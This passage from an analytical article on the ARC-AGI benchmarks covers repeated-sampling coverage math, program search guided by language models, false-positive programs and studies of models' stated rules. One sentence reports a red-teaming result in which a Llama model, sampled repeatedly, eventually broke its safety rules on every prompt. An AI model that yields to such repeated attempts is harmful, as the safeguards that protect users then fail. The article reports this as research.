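| How far does the model narrow the search? | Not far, so the solver still needs a great many tries | Very far, even when the rule is unfamiliar | Very far for familiar kinds of rule, much less for others |
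| Do programs that fit the demonstrations capture the rule? | Often not, because among enough tries some wrong program will fit | Usually, because the model has worked out the rule | Usually, if the task resembles the training data |
| Do the scores carry over to new puzzles? | Only where the solver can check many tries cheaply | Yes, including to new formats | Only to puzzles like those in the training data |
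| Does the cost of the search matter? | Yes, because a high cost suggests that tries have replaced insight | Less, if the solver finds rules that are new to it | Yes, and the cost of training matters too |

Experiments can answer the questions about narrowing, fit and new puzzles, but the question about cost also depends on what people mean by intelligence. Pfister and Jud include efficiency in their definition, so they count an inefficient search against a solver even if it finds the right rule. They also object that ARC's competitions limit the computing power an entry may use during the test but ignore what its developers spent on training. Chollet has also defined intelligence as efficiency, yet he called o3-preview a breakthrough when its larger run cost thousands of dollars per task. He expected the price to fall quickly.

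## How much the language model narrows the search

Greenblatt's score rose by roughly the same number of points each time he doubled the number of programs GPT-4o wrote. ARC Prize compared this pattern to the one that brute-force searches produce. Blind and guided searches both produce it when tasks vary enormously in difficulty, so the resemblance, though real, doesn't show that GPT-4o was searching blindly. The number of programs needed to reach a given score is more informative, because better guesses reduce it.

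### The coverage formula

Suppose a model has a probability p_i of writing a correct program for task i each time it tries, and that its tries are independent. All k tries fail with probability (1 − p_i)^k, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p_i)^k.

Coverage is the average of this quantity over all N tasks:

C(k) = (1/N) × Σ [1 − (1 − p_i)^k].

If the model solves a task once in 1,000 tries on average, it has a 10% chance of writing at least one correct program in 100 samples, a 63% chance in 1,000, and a chance above 99.99% in 10,000. Most of this increase happens when the number of samples, k, is around 1/p, where p is the chance that a single sample is correct.

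Bay and Yearick (2026) prove in *When More Sampling Hurts* that using the average p in place of each task's own p always overstates coverage when tasks differ in difficulty. For example, if a model has a 20% chance on half the tasks and no chance on the rest, its average chance is 10%. A task with a 10% chance would almost certainly be solved within 50 samples, but this model's coverage can never exceed 50%. Bay and Yearick also prove that coverage levels off at the share of tasks on which p is above zero.

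The formula assumes that a model's tries at the same problem are independent. Bay and Yearick measured almost no dependence between tries in plain sampling, but in refinement loops each program depends on earlier ones. Greenblatt had GPT-4o repair some of its programs, so the formula describes his system only approximately.

### Why the line is straight

A hypothetical benchmark has 100 tasks in ten equal groups. One solver's chance of solving a task with a single sample is 1 in 10 in the first group, 1 in 100 in the second, and so on down to 1 in 10 billion in the tenth, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale. A second solver has a thousandth of the first solver's chance on each task. The formula gives the following coverage.

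| Samples per task | First solver | Second solver |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7.6% | 0.0% |
| 100 | 17.4% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 27.4% | 1.1% |
| 10,000 | 37.4% | 7.4% |
| 100,000 | 47.4% | 17.4% |
| 1,000,000 | 57.4% | 27.4% |

Each tenfold increase in k brings one more group within reach, adding ten tasks. In general, if the tasks' chances of being solved are spread evenly across d powers of ten, each tenfold increase adds 1/d of the tasks until the hardest are within reach.

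After a slow start, the second solver also gains ten points for each tenfold increase in samples. Its line is 30 points lower, so it needs 1,000 times as many samples to match any of the first solver's scores. Someone who compared only the slopes would miss this difference in how well the two solvers guess.

Blind enumeration involves no chance, because it tries programs in a fixed order and solves the task when it reaches the correct one. But the result is similar. A DSL with 100 operations has 100 times as many five-step programs as four-step ones. If equal numbers of tasks need one step, two steps, three steps and so on, each hundredfold increase in the number of programs tried lets the search solve the same number of additional tasks.

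The line would not be straight if the tasks were more alike in difficulty. If the chances of solving each task with one sample were spread evenly between 0 and 1 on a linear scale, the share of tasks unsolved after k samples would be 1/(k + 1). Coverage would rise steeply and flatten almost at once, with 10% of the tasks unsolved after nine samples and 1% after 99.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) show in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* that the chance of failing any single task falls exponentially with the number of attempts, k. The average failure rate across tasks can fall much more slowly, in proportion to k^(−b), if there are enough very hard tasks. This requires the density of tasks with a single-attempt success rate p near 0 to be proportional to p^(b − 1). For small b, and as long as k is not too large, k^(−b) is close to 1 − b ln k, which is linear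 in the logarithm of k.

### Repeated sampling in practice

*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024), the largest early test of these ideas, drew up to 10,000 samples per problem from models of many sizes on mathematics and programming problems. For the Llama 3 and Gemma models, coverage (the share of problems solved by at least one sample) rose almost linearly with the logarithm of the number of samples over several orders of magnitude. On a set of competitive programming problems, the very small Gemma-2B went from 0.02% coverage with one sample to 7.1% with 10,000.

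Brown and colleagues also found that models from the same family had curves with similar slopes but different horizontal positions, like the two solvers in the table. The fit was not perfect, and one model's curve on formal mathematics problems differed noticeably. The Pythia models solved none of the programming problems, even with 10,000 samples. Brown and colleagues suspect that these models had seen too little code in training. If so, their chance of solving a problem on each attempt was too low for any practical amount of sampling to help.

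Schaeffer and colleagues then checked the explanation against the Pythia models' results in mathematics, where the success rates on individual problems had the predicted long tail of very hard cases. They found an exception in a separate experiment, in which researchers repeatedly tried to make models break their safety rules. One Llama model eventually broke them on every prompt within the sampling limit. Its curve rose faster than a power law allows, as the explanation predicts when there are no extremely hard cases.

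High coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct sample, leads to a high score only if the solver can recognise the correct sample. When Llama-3-8B-Instruct attempted a set of mathematics problems, coverage rose from 82.9% with 100 samples to 98.44% with 10,000, but the best score from choosing answers by voting or with a model trained to score them rose only from 40.50% to 41.41%. ARC solvers can select better because they can filter out programs that fail on the puzzle's example pairs.

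Pourcel and colleagues report ARC-AGI-1 scores that allow a rough comparison between models. Mistral-Large-2 solved 2.5% of the public evaluation tasks with one program per task and 19.75% with 6,000, an average gain of about 4.6 percentage points for each tenfold increase in programs. Google's reasoning model Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 38.25% with a single program. If Mistral-Large-2 kept improving at the same rate, it would need about 70 million programs per task to match that score.

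The line extends far beyond the two points it is based on, and Pourcel and colleagues expect a fixed model's search to level off. Gemini also reasons at length before it writes its program, so one of its samples takes far more computation than one of Mistral's. Still, a gap this large means that the models differ greatly in how often they write a correct program, and readers can infer little about a score from the number of samples alone.

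### How likely a correct program is

A DSL with 100 operations allows 100^10, or 10^20, sequences of ten operations. If only one of them were correct, the chance of finding it in 2,048 random picks would be about 2 in 10^17. Yet GPT-4o solved 43% of the semi-private tasks with 2,048 programs per task.

The coverage formula also gives an estimate of p, GPT-4o's chance of writing a correct program in one try. For an even chance of at least one success in 2,048 tries, p has to be about 1 in 3,000. On most of the tasks it solved, GPT-4o must therefore have given correct programs a combined probability of at least one in a few thousand. A chance of 1 in 3,000 is about 3 × 10^16 times that of a random pick from 10^20 sequences.

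This factor overstates how much the model narrows the search. Many sequences carry out the same rule, so a random pick has more than one way to succeed. Many rules in ARC-AGI-1 also need fewer than ten operations. A four-step program is one of 100 million in the same DSL, so a 1 in 3,000 chance is about 33,000 times better than picking one at random. In addition, GPT-4o wrote Python, which has no comparable list of 100 operations. The narrowing is very large for long programs and more modest for short ones, so no single factor describes it.

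On HySynth's task with the grey objects, GPT-4o wrote one correct program in 125 samples, while the unguided search needed about 450,000 programs, or 3,600 times as many. Because this ratio is based on only one correct program, it could easily be several times too high or too low.

LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) made a larger comparison in *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, a psychology study of why people give wrong answers to ARC tasks. They looked for small changes to a correct program that would make it produce a particular wrong answer. For example, someone who mirrors a shape instead of rotating it may be following a program that differs from the correct one by a single operation.

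The team first tried every valid single-line change to 400 correct programs written in Hodel's DSL of 160 operations. The resulting 16.7 million programs reproduced 25.8% of the wrong attempts. Gemini 3 Pro then proposed 15 changes for each distinct wrong answer, or about 40,000 in all. These reproduced 52.5% of the wrong attempts, twice as many, with about 400 times fewer candidates.

The comparison favors the model in two ways. Gemini could change up to eight lines, while the exhaustive search changed only one because there were too many combinations to search deeper. Gemini was also given the correct program and the exact grid it had to reproduce. An ARC solver has neither, so the experiment measures how well a model narrows a search when it has both.

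LeGris and colleagues also needed correct programs for the public evaluation tasks, so their work is closer to ordinary solving. They showed Gemini 3.1 Pro five worked solutions to other tasks and sampled five programs for each new task. At least one program was correct for 361 of 392 tasks, or 92%. For an even chance of success in five tries, each program needs about a 13% chance of being correct, compared with 1 in 3,000 for GPT-4o's 2,048 tries. Hodel's DSL allows more than 10^22 sequences of ten operations, so the number of tries can explain very little of this result.

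Some of Gemini's success may come from memorization, because the public evaluation tasks have been online since 2019 and its training data may include them or discussions of their solutions.

### The estimate of 100 million programs

In 2024 Chollet and colleagues estimated that an approach like Greenblatt's could reach 85% on ARC-AGI-1, the competition's target, if it generated, tested and debugged about 100 million programs per task. Together with Greenblatt's 43%, this implies a gain of

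(85 − 43) ÷ log₂(100,000,000 ÷ 2,048) = 42 ÷ 15.6 ≈ 2.7 points per doubling.

The same calculation for o3-preview, which went from 75.7% with six samples to 87.5% with 1,024, gives

(87.5 − 75.7) ÷ log₂(1,024 ÷ 6) = 11.8 ÷ 7.4 ≈ 1.6 points per doubling.

o3-preview had already solved three quarters of the tasks with six samples, and any curve has to flatten as it approaches 100%, so its smaller gain doesn't show that it searched less well. A better comparison is the number of programs GPT-4o would have needed to reach the same scores if it had gained 2.7 points with every doubling. The table includes Berman's 2025 system, whose candidates are instructions in English.

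| Solver | Candidates per task | ARC-AGI-1 score | GPT-4o programs needed for the same score |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-preview | 6 | 75.7% | 9 million |
| Berman's system with Grok-4 | up to 40 | 79.6% | 25 million |
| o3-preview | 1,024 | 87.5% | 190 million |

The candidates differ greatly in size, so comparing token counts is fairer than comparing numbers of candidates. If each of GPT-4o's nine million programs took only 100 tokens, they would total 900 million tokens, still about 2,700 times the roughly 335,000 in o3-preview's six samples. Part of o3-preview's advantage may come from the 300 ARC tasks in its training data.

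Chollet and colleagues' estimate of 100 million programs also extrapolates Greenblatt's line to a budget almost 50,000 times larger than his. Nobody has tested GPT-4o with anywhere near that many programs. When Pourcel and colleagues ran their search with their smallest model and no retraining, it stopped improving after about 5,200 programs. If GPT-4o had no chance on more than 15% of the tasks, no number of programs would have taken it to 85%, so the estimate would be too low.

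The estimate of 100 million was far too high as a forecast of what it would take to solve ARC-AGI-1, however, because it held the model fixed. ARC Prize had used the figure to argue that such a search was impractical, which was true for GPT-4o. But three months after ARC Prize first published the figure, o3-preview passed 85% with 1,024 samples. By July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had scored above 90% on both ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 at a very low cost per task, Alberto reports in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*.

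The results of ARC Prize's own competition are also hard to explain by larger budgets alone, because the competition limits the hardware and running time of every entry. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning score on ARC-AGI-2 rose from 24.03% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026. Entrants could fit in more tries by making their software faster. But if each doubling of tries added 2.7 points, as estimated for GPT-4o, a rise of 67 points would take about 25 doublings, or more than 30 million times as many tries.

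### Search without a language model

GPT-4o's 43% looks less impressive beside the scores of solvers that use no language model. The best enumeration entry in the 2020 competition solved 20% of the private tasks, and the best single enumeration entry since then reached 40%. The 2020 entries pooled together solved 49%, but that figure, like the 99% for groups of people in H-ARC, isn't the score of any single solver.

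Chollet and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that program search guided by deep learning did not yet decisively beat brute force. In *ARC-AGI 2025*, the blogger lewish (2025) attributes this to a trade-off in which a neural network improves each guess but needs much more computation to make it. Suppose a language model writes a correct program once in 1,000 tries and can write 1,000 programs in an hour. An enumerator that needs ten million tries does about as well if it can test ten million programs in an hour.

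Computer chess went through a similar period, as lewish points out. Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, relied on fast search and hand-written rules until 2020, when its developers added a neural network. In ARC, the balance shifted from search toward language models soon after 2024, as ARC-AGI-2 made blind search less useful and language models improved at guessing.

AlexNot searches without a neural network and still scored 13.33% on the public ARC-AGI-2 tasks. Case and Danger combined it with the winning neural solver from the 2025 competition, and the combination scored 31.53% on the competition leaderboard, 7.5 points above the neural solver's winning score. The two scores may come from different tasks, but the gain suggests that AlexNot solves some tasks the neural solver misses.

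But AlexNot's hand-written pattern matchers guide its search, so its score doesn't measure unguided enumeration, which would presumably score lower.

The genetic search in *Combining LLMs and Genetic Search for ARC-AGI-2* allows a more direct test, because it can start with or without a language model's programs. The test used a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on 60 public evaluation tasks. Each program has up to 20 steps drawn from 41 operations, so there are more than 10^32 possible sequences, not counting the settings for each operation. The genetic algorithm can test about 1.6 million programs per task.

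The model's own programs solved two of the 60 tasks. Evolution solved four more, after 22, 35, 50 and 80 generations. The model had written no correct program for these four, but blind recombination could make one from what it had written. When the search started from random programs instead, it never found one that reproduced all the demonstration outputs. In three of these runs, the best programs got 80% to 94% of the output cells right, though a program that accurate can still be far from the rule.

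This control has serious weaknesses, and the paper does not present it as a clean experiment. Its settings changed during development, some runs used only 27 of the 41 operations, and the researcher had used 20 of the 60 tasks while building the system.

The algorithm's settings probably put random starts at a further disadvantage. Each step in a program has a 0.09% chance of mutating, and a mutation has only a 0.5% chance of changing each of the step's six values. Across 8,000 programs, about four values change per generation. The search therefore mostly reshuffles the steps it began with, and a population that lacks a necessary step is unlikely to acquire it. With more mutation, random starts might have solved a few of the easier tasks.

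## Whether a program that fits the examples has found the rule

Even when a language model narrows the search well, the solver can end up with the wrong program. A program can pass the filter and still fail on the test input, as the left-column rule did in the first sample task.

Bober-Irizar and Banerjee (2024), in *Neural networks for abstraction and reasoning*, sort the failures of ARC solvers into three classes. The solver's language may be unable to express the rule, the search may run out of time, or the solver may find a program that fits the demonstrations but is wrong. Because Python can express any ARC rule, a solver that writes Python never fails in the first way, but it can also write many wrong programs that fit the demonstrations.

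### How many wrong programs pass the filter

Suppose a solver tries N wrong programs, and each has a probability q of reproducing every demonstration output. On average, Nq of them pass the filter. The probability q can be extremely small or large enough to be a concern.

The probability q that a wrong program fits all the demonstration pairs is tiny if it can fit only by luck. In a task with three pairs whose outputs are 3×3 grids, a program that coloured cells at random would match one output with probability 1 in 10^9, and all three with probability 1 in 10^27. Real programs aren't random, since they copy much of the input and preserve its shapes. But even if a wrong program had a 1 in 1,000 chance of matching each output independently, q would be 1 in a billion. A solver could then test 100 million wrong programs and expect 0.1 false positives.

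When wrong rules resemble the right one, q is much larger. In the earlier invented puzzle, mirroring the grid and rotating it by half a turn gave the same result on both demonstrations, because the top and bottom rows of each input matched. Suppose the designer intended the half turn, and the model writes a half turn in 2% of its samples and a mirroring in 5%. The solver then finds about two correct programs and five false positives in 100 samples, and about 200 and 500 in 10,000. The extra samples don't improve the odds that a surviving program is correct, and they make the wrong grid more certain to win the vote. The solver could still solve this task with its second permitted answer, unless the model also wrote another wrong rule more often than the right one.

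More sampling does the most harm on tasks where the model has no chance of writing the correct program. If one sample in 5,000 is a false positive, the chance of getting at least one is 2% with 100 samples and 86% with 10,000. A solver with a large budget will therefore often find a program that fits the demonstrations but is wrong. This makes no difference if the solver would have failed anyway, but some systems submit a directly predicted grid only when no program fits the demonstrations, so a false positive can displace a correct answer.

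If programs fit only by luck, each extra demonstration pair divides q by another 1,000. But extra pairs can't distinguish the mirroring from the half turn unless the top and bottom rows differ, and one such pair is enough.

People's mistakes suggest that wrong rules are often small variations on the right one. LeGris and colleagues made small changes to correct programs and reproduced 49% of people's non-trivial wrong answers to ARC-AGI-1 tasks (3,636 of 7,402). The altered programs don't necessarily fit every demonstration, but they show which wrong ideas people tend to have about a puzzle.

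A puzzle designer can check in advance whether a similar but wrong rule would also fit the examples. Nguyen and Trinh built this check into the generator that made most of their synthetic training tasks, each with five demonstration pairs and one test pair. The generator compares the intended rule with up to eight similar rules and with every program that differs from it in one place. It accepts a task only if each competitor is wrong on at least two of the six pairs, so at least one demonstration rules the competitor out even if the test pair is one of the two. It also rejects tasks that any of 12 shortcuts can solve, such as cropping the grid or looking up colours in a fixed table. Those shortcuts had solved 15.7% of the tasks from one of the team's earlier generators. The check covers only a finite list of competitors, and Nguyen and Trinh never tested whether people could infer the rules.

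Incomplete tests cause the same problem in programming contests. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022) estimates that 62% of the programs that passed its dataset's original tests were wrong. Adding test cases and dropping problems that still had too few cut this to 4%. An ARC solver cannot add tests, because it doesn't know the correct output for any new grid.

### Short programs and votes

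Several solvers prefer the shorter of two programs that both fit. This is partly because there are far fewer short programs, so a short one is less likely to fit by coincidence. A DSL with 100 operations has 10,000 two-step programs and ten billion five-step ones. If a wrong program has a one-in-a-million chance of fitting the demonstrations, the expected number that fit by luck is about 0.01 among the two-step programs and 10,000 among the five-step ones. A two-step program that fits has therefore probably captured a real pattern, while a five-step program may well fit by luck.

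Puzzle designers also tend to choose simple rules, and ARC's design relies on solvers expecting this. But program length is a poor guide to choosing between near misses. In Python, the half turn is a few characters longer than the mirroring, while a DSL could offer each as a single operation, so the effect of preferring shorter programs would depend on how the language was designed. Pourcel and colleagues also favour shorter programs when they select training data for SOAR, but they do so to save time, because a model trained on long programs writes long ones.

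Voting removes a false positive if the correct programs outnumber it, but it can't help if the model writes the wrong rule more often than the right one, and it may do little if only one program fits. SOAR scores each output grid by the number of programs that produced it plus 1,000 times their average accuracy on the demonstrations. A grid produced by a single program that fits every demonstration scores 1,001. It beats a grid produced by 300 programs that each miss one demonstration pair in three, which scores about 967.

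### Measured failures of the filter

Li, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Combining Induction and Transduction for Abstract Reasoning*, directly measured false positives, which are programs that fit the demonstrations but give a wrong test output. They trained a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, to write programs for synthetic puzzles, then tested it on the 400 public evaluation tasks of ARC-AGI-1. About 9% of the sampled programs that fit the demonstrations were false positives. About half of these came from tasks where most of the programs that fit were right, so a majority vote would have eliminated them.

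Studies of the harder ARC-AGI-2 found higher rates.

| Solver | Test set | Programs that fit every demonstration | Share wrong on the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, trained Llama 3.1 8B | ARC-AGI-1, public | not given | about 9% |
| Nguyen and Trinh, original Qwen3.8-27B | ARC-AGI-2, public | 98 of 344 | 22% |
| Nguyen and Trinh, retrained model with shorter reasoning | ARC-AGI-2, public | 37 of 172 | 27% |
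| *Combining LLMs and Genetic Search for ARC-AGI-2* | ARC-AGI-2, 60 public tasks | 9 | 33% |

The rows aren't strictly comparable. Li and colleagues count sampled programs, so an easy task that yields hundreds of correct programs can pull their rate down. The genetic search contributes at most one program per task, because it stops at the first fit. Its sample is only nine programs, so its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 10% to about 70%. Still, higher rates on ARC-AGI-2 make sense, because its tasks combine several rules, and a few demonstrations may not show every way those rules interact.

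False positives did little harm to the retrained model's score in the third row, because the solver could submit both the program's output and the grid the model had written directly. Adding the programs raised the number of test inputs solved from 41 to 50 of 172.

The genetic search shows how false positives can build up as a search continues. Its language model wrote programs that fit three of the tasks, and one of the three failed the test. Evolution then found programs that fit six more. The four found by generation 80 were correct, and the two found in generations 102 and 162 were wrong. At 8,000 programs per generation, the search had tested about 1.3 million by generation 162, which gave wrong programs many more chances to fit. But the order could also be chance, since two wrong programs out of six would be the last two one time in 15, or it could reflect difficulty, since the tasks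 that take longest are probably also the hardest.

In a related measurement, Pourcel and colleagues found that SOAR's voting scored 9.5 points lower on average on the training tasks than a perfect selector would have scored with the same programs. This gap differs from a false-positive rate because it leaves out tasks on which false positives passed and no program was right, and it may include tasks on which the correct grid came from a program that had failed a demonstration. The team found enough false positives to treat them as a separate category when training SOAR to revise programs, and could identify them because the answers to the training tasks are public.

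In these measurements, between two thirds and nine tenths of the programs that passed the filter were also right on the test. This is hard to reconcile with the strongest compute reading, in which most programs that fit the examples do so by accident because so many were tried. The result is equally consistent with the adaptation and training readings, because a model could write the right program either by working out the rule or by recognising a familiar one.

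### When the answer is right and the rule is not

A false positive is a program that fits the demonstrations but fails the test input. A program with the wrong rule can also pass the test. The test is just one more example, so a rule that relies on a coincidence in the demonstrations may work there too. ARC scores don't show when this happens, because scoring checks only the output grids.

Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, asked models for their rules as well as their answers. They used ConceptARC, a set of puzzles in the ARC format that two of them had published with a colleague in 2023. Each puzzle centres on one of 16 basic concepts, such as "inside and outside" or "same and different", and is meant to be easy for people. There are 30 test grids for each concept, and the study counts each of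 the 480 grids as a task.

The team gave the tasks to OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, with prompts similar to ARC Prize's. Each model had one attempt per task and had to return a rule in plain English along with its output grid. The team compared the models' answers with those people gave in the original ConceptARC study. With the puzzles as text, medium reasoning effort and no tools, o3 got 77.1% of the grids right, Gemini 66.0% and Claude 60.2%. People got 73.0%. Claude's score would have been 72.5% if the team had accepted correct grids in the wrong format.

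Beger and colleagues then sorted the rules by hand into three groups:

- An *intended* rule fits the demonstrations and uses the concept the puzzle was designed around.
- An *unintended* rule fits the demonstrations in some other way.
- An *incorrect* rule does not fit the demonstrations.

In one puzzle, the solver has to remove the top and bottom objects from a grid. Claude stated this rule, but Gemini proposed sorting the objects from smallest to largest, breaking ties by the number that represents each object's colour, and removing the first two. Gemini's rule fits every demonstration only because of the sizes and colours the designers happened to choose, and it produced a wrong test grid. In another puzzle, the answer is the colour in the middle of a row. Claude looked for the colours that appear least often and returned the one with the second-smallest number, which happened to be correct.

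The next table describes the rules behind correct grids, for runs in which the models received text and could use Python.

| | Correct grids | Intended rule | Unintended rule | Incorrect rule | Unclassified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 1.1% |
| People | 73.0% | 74.0% | 3.2% | 4.1% | 18.8% |

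More than a quarter of the correct grids from o3 and Gemini came with an unintended or incorrect rule. For people the figure is about 7%, or 9% excluding the rules the team could not classify. When o3 worked without tools, 22.4% of its correct grids came with an unintended rule. A filter that checks rules against the demonstrations would have rejected the incorrect rules but passed all the unintended ones, which fit the demonstrations.

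The study also classified the models' rules for wrong grids, so we can calculate how often each kind of rule led to a right answer. In the runs with Python, o3 stated an intended rule for about 275 of the 480 tasks, and about 264 of those answers (96%) were right. It stated an unintended rule for about 137 tasks, and about 76 of those answers (55%) were right. Gemini's figures were similar, at 95% and 54%. Puzzles that are hard for other reasons may produce both unintended rules and wrong answers, so the type of rule may not explain the whole difference. But the gap is large, which suggests that unintended rules are often false positives that the test happens not to catch.

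A model might not have used its stated rule to reach its answer. Beger and colleagues checked whether each output grid followed from the rule given with it, and in these text runs 92–98% did. Classifying the rules also requires judgement. When four people independently classified 192 rules, each pair agreed on about 85%.

The rules also varied between runs. On a subset of 48 tasks, a model's rules fell into the same category in all three runs only about 55% of the time. Across all its text runs, o3 produced the intended rule at least once for 86% of the 480 tasks, compared with 57% in the single run described above. So o3 could often produce the intended rule for tasks where that single run had produced a different one, and a solver that sampled repeatedly might have found it.

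With images instead of text, accuracy understated how often the model found the intended rule. Even with Python, o3 got only 29.2% of the grids right, but it stated the intended rule for 40.0% of the tasks. It often understood the puzzle and then misread the size of the grid or put an object in slightly the wrong place.

These results cover single answers from models released in 2025, not program search, and the team did not test the highest reasoning settings. People solved the puzzles as images, and nobody recorded their rules for the grids they got wrong. The figures show that a correct grid can come from a wrong rule, but they don't measure how often this happens in a system that samples thousands of programs, or in a model from late 2026.

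### What happens when colours are numbers

Gemini's colour-sorting rule was possible only because the model received the grid as digits. With magenta written as 6 and blue as 1, a solver can sort colours, take the largest, or separate odd from even, although colours in a picture have no numerical order. Each operation adds wrong rules that may fit a few demonstrations by accident. The left-column rule in the first sample task was one such rule, since it chose the larger of two numbers.

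In another ConceptARC puzzle, the solver has to tell from the layout which of two colours is out of place. In both demonstrations, that colour happened to have the higher colour number, and o3 picked it by that number. The rest of o3's rule did depend on position, since it spread the chosen colour straight upward over the other.

To test how much models depend on the digits, Beger and colleagues replaced them with symbols such as "!" and "@" and gave the public evaluation tasks to GPT-5.2 at medium effort. In two runs on ARC-AGI-1, its score fell from 77.2% to 63.2% and from 80.8% to 67.1%. On ARC-AGI-2 it fell from 22.5% to 16.8% and from 23.5% to 13.5%. The puzzles were otherwise identical, so a solver that treated the digits as arbitrary labels should have scored about the same.

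Beger and colleagues conclude that training on ARC tasks has fitted the model to the usual digits. Alternatively, the model may split unusual strings of punctuation into tokens less neatly, making the grids harder to read, or it may have been using shortcuts based on number order. The experiment, which they call preliminary, doesn't separate these causes. The model kept about five sixths of its ARC-AGI-1 score after the change, so familiarity with the digits accounts for only a modest part of that score.

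People might use the same shortcuts if they saw the puzzles as digits, but nobody has tested this. Beger and colleagues reply that, whatever people would do with digits, a high score is not enough to infer humanlike abstraction.

### Shared concepts or shared operations

A model might state odd rules and still represent the underlying concepts internally. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) looked for such representations in open models. They wrote a generator that builds a puzzle from a scene, a way of selecting objects in it, and an action to perform on them. For example, the rule might be to recolour the objects inside a rectangle. They used the generator to make 1,600 new puzzles, 100 for each of ConceptARC's 16 concepts, and checked them all by hand. They corrected the 6.2% of first versions in which the rule was inconsistent or the examples left it ambiguous.

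Mondorf and colleagues found that the models mostly grouped puzzles by what happens to the objects rather than by concept. The models' representations of recolouring puzzles were close to each other, as were those of puzzles about moving things, even when the scenes and rules differed a great deal. A model that grouped puzzles by concept would represent "recolour what is inside the box" similarly to "delete what is inside the box".

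This is evidence of real abstraction, because the models treat moving a line and moving a square as the same kind of event. But the categories are not the ones ConceptARC was designed around. The models may still have a concept of "inside", since a representation can contain information that is too weak to determine the main clusters. The result suggests that these models represent the action more prominently than the objects it applies to, and a solver that picks the right action for the wrong objects will produce the kind of near miss that passes a filter.

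The new puzzles also test rules more severely, because each has ten test grids. The best model, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63.5% of the individual grids right, but every model got all ten right on fewer than 24% of the puzzles. If a model either found the rule or didn't, and always applied it correctly, the two figures would be equal. If its errors fell at random across all grids, 63.5% accuracy would give ten out of ten on about 1% of puzzles. The actual result lies between these extremes. Some failures must come from rules that work only on certain grids, and others from slips in writing out a grid, since these models wrote the grids themselves instead of running a program.

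### Whether an unhuman rule counts

One could reply to Beger and colleagues that finding a rule people wouldn't naturally choose still counts as discovery. Many rules fit any small set of examples, and which one counts as right depends partly on what people find natural. A model that sorts shapes by size and colour number has still found a pattern that fits all the examples it was given. A strange rule may even be better evidence of adaptation than a familiar one, because the model is unlikely to have memorised it.

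Beger and colleagues accept part of this. They don't call unintended rules incorrect, and they agree that reasoning unlike a human's can be an advantage, for example in finding patterns in protein sequences. But they object that people will find it hard to understand or rely on a system that doesn't share human concepts.

A stronger objection is that o3's unintended rules failed on the next grid almost half the time, so many of them did not produce the same results as the intended rules. The reply holds for an unintended rule that keeps working on new grids, but a benchmark with one or two test grids per puzzle can't reliably identify such rules.

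A program can fit every example without having found the rule. In one puzzle, the solver has to find the shape at the bottom of a pile of overlapping shapes. Claude's program picks the colour that fills the smallest share of its own bounding box. That colour often belongs to the shape that the others cover most. The program fits the demonstrations and gives the right answer on all three of the puzzle's test grids. Showing the flaw would take a new grid in which the bottom shape doesn't fill the smallest share of its box.

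## Whether the scores carry over to new puzzles

A new kind of puzzle can reveal that a solver's methods don't carry over, much as a new grid can reveal that a program has the wrong rule. ARC Prize has changed the puzzles twice, first by making the rules harder in ARC-AGI-2 and then by replacing the demonstrations with games in ARC-AGI-3.

If adaptation explains the scores, they should mostly hold up after changes like these to the puzzles. If compute explains them, they should hold up only where the solver can still check many attempts with little computation. If training explains them, they should drop sharply with each change and recover once developers have trained models on the new kind of puzzle.

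A recovery in scores is weak evidence by itself, because improving a model's general reasoning also raises its score. First attempts at a new format are more informative, and so are results on puzzles that no company had a reason to train for.

### ARC-AGI-2 and the first drop

Simple search could solve nearly half of the ARC-AGI-1 tasks. When ARC Prize assembled the evaluation sets for ARC-AGI-2, it left out the tasks that entries to the 2020 competition had solved. Many of the new tasks require several rules in sequence, or contain shapes that act as symbols whose meaning the solver has to work out from the demonstrations. According to the paper *ARC-AGI-3*, people take about 30 seconds on average to solve an ARC-AGI-1 task and about 300 seconds to solve an ARC-AGI-2 task. Search can still solve some ARC-AGI-2 tasks, as Case and Danger showed with AlexNot.

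ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025. Two refinement systems from that year, Berman's evolved English instructions and Pang's library of programs, used Grok-4, so their scores can be compared with the model's own.

| Solver | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 alone | 66.7% | 16.0% | 50.7 |
| Pang's system | 77.1% | 26.0% | 51.1 |
| Berman's system | 79.6% | 29.4% | 50.2 |

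Grok-4 scored about 50 points lower on the new puzzles, both alone and with each of the two harnesses. Each harness still added 10 to 13 points, so the drop came from Grok-4 being less able to find the rules.

The drop doesn't settle which reading is right. Longer rules take more tries to find, so a solver with a fixed budget should solve fewer of them, but they are also less likely to resemble anything in a model's training data. A solver might also adapt well to simple rules and still fail on long ones. People did not show the same drop. Individuals solved 60% of ARC-AGI-1 tasks within two attempts in the H-ARC study and, in a separate study, 66% of the ARC-AGI-2 test grids they attempted. The figures are only roughly comparable because the studies tested different people under different conditions, but they suggest that people's methods still worked on the harder set, though people took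 much longer to solve it.

Machines' scores caught up in a little over a year. Chollet and colleagues report that the best competition entry of 2025 scored 24%. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that the model scored 90.4% in July 2026. The winning competition entry reached 91.25% in December.

Some of this progress needed no general knowledge. Faisal reports that a model with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the 2026 competition's public leaderboard. That is higher than the 2025 winning score, though the tasks may differ, and the network is far too small to store a large language model's knowledge. Training on the puzzles alone can therefore produce a score of about a third on ARC-AGI-2. The leading models' advantage over that score could come from better reasoning or from more practice.

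### Games without instructions

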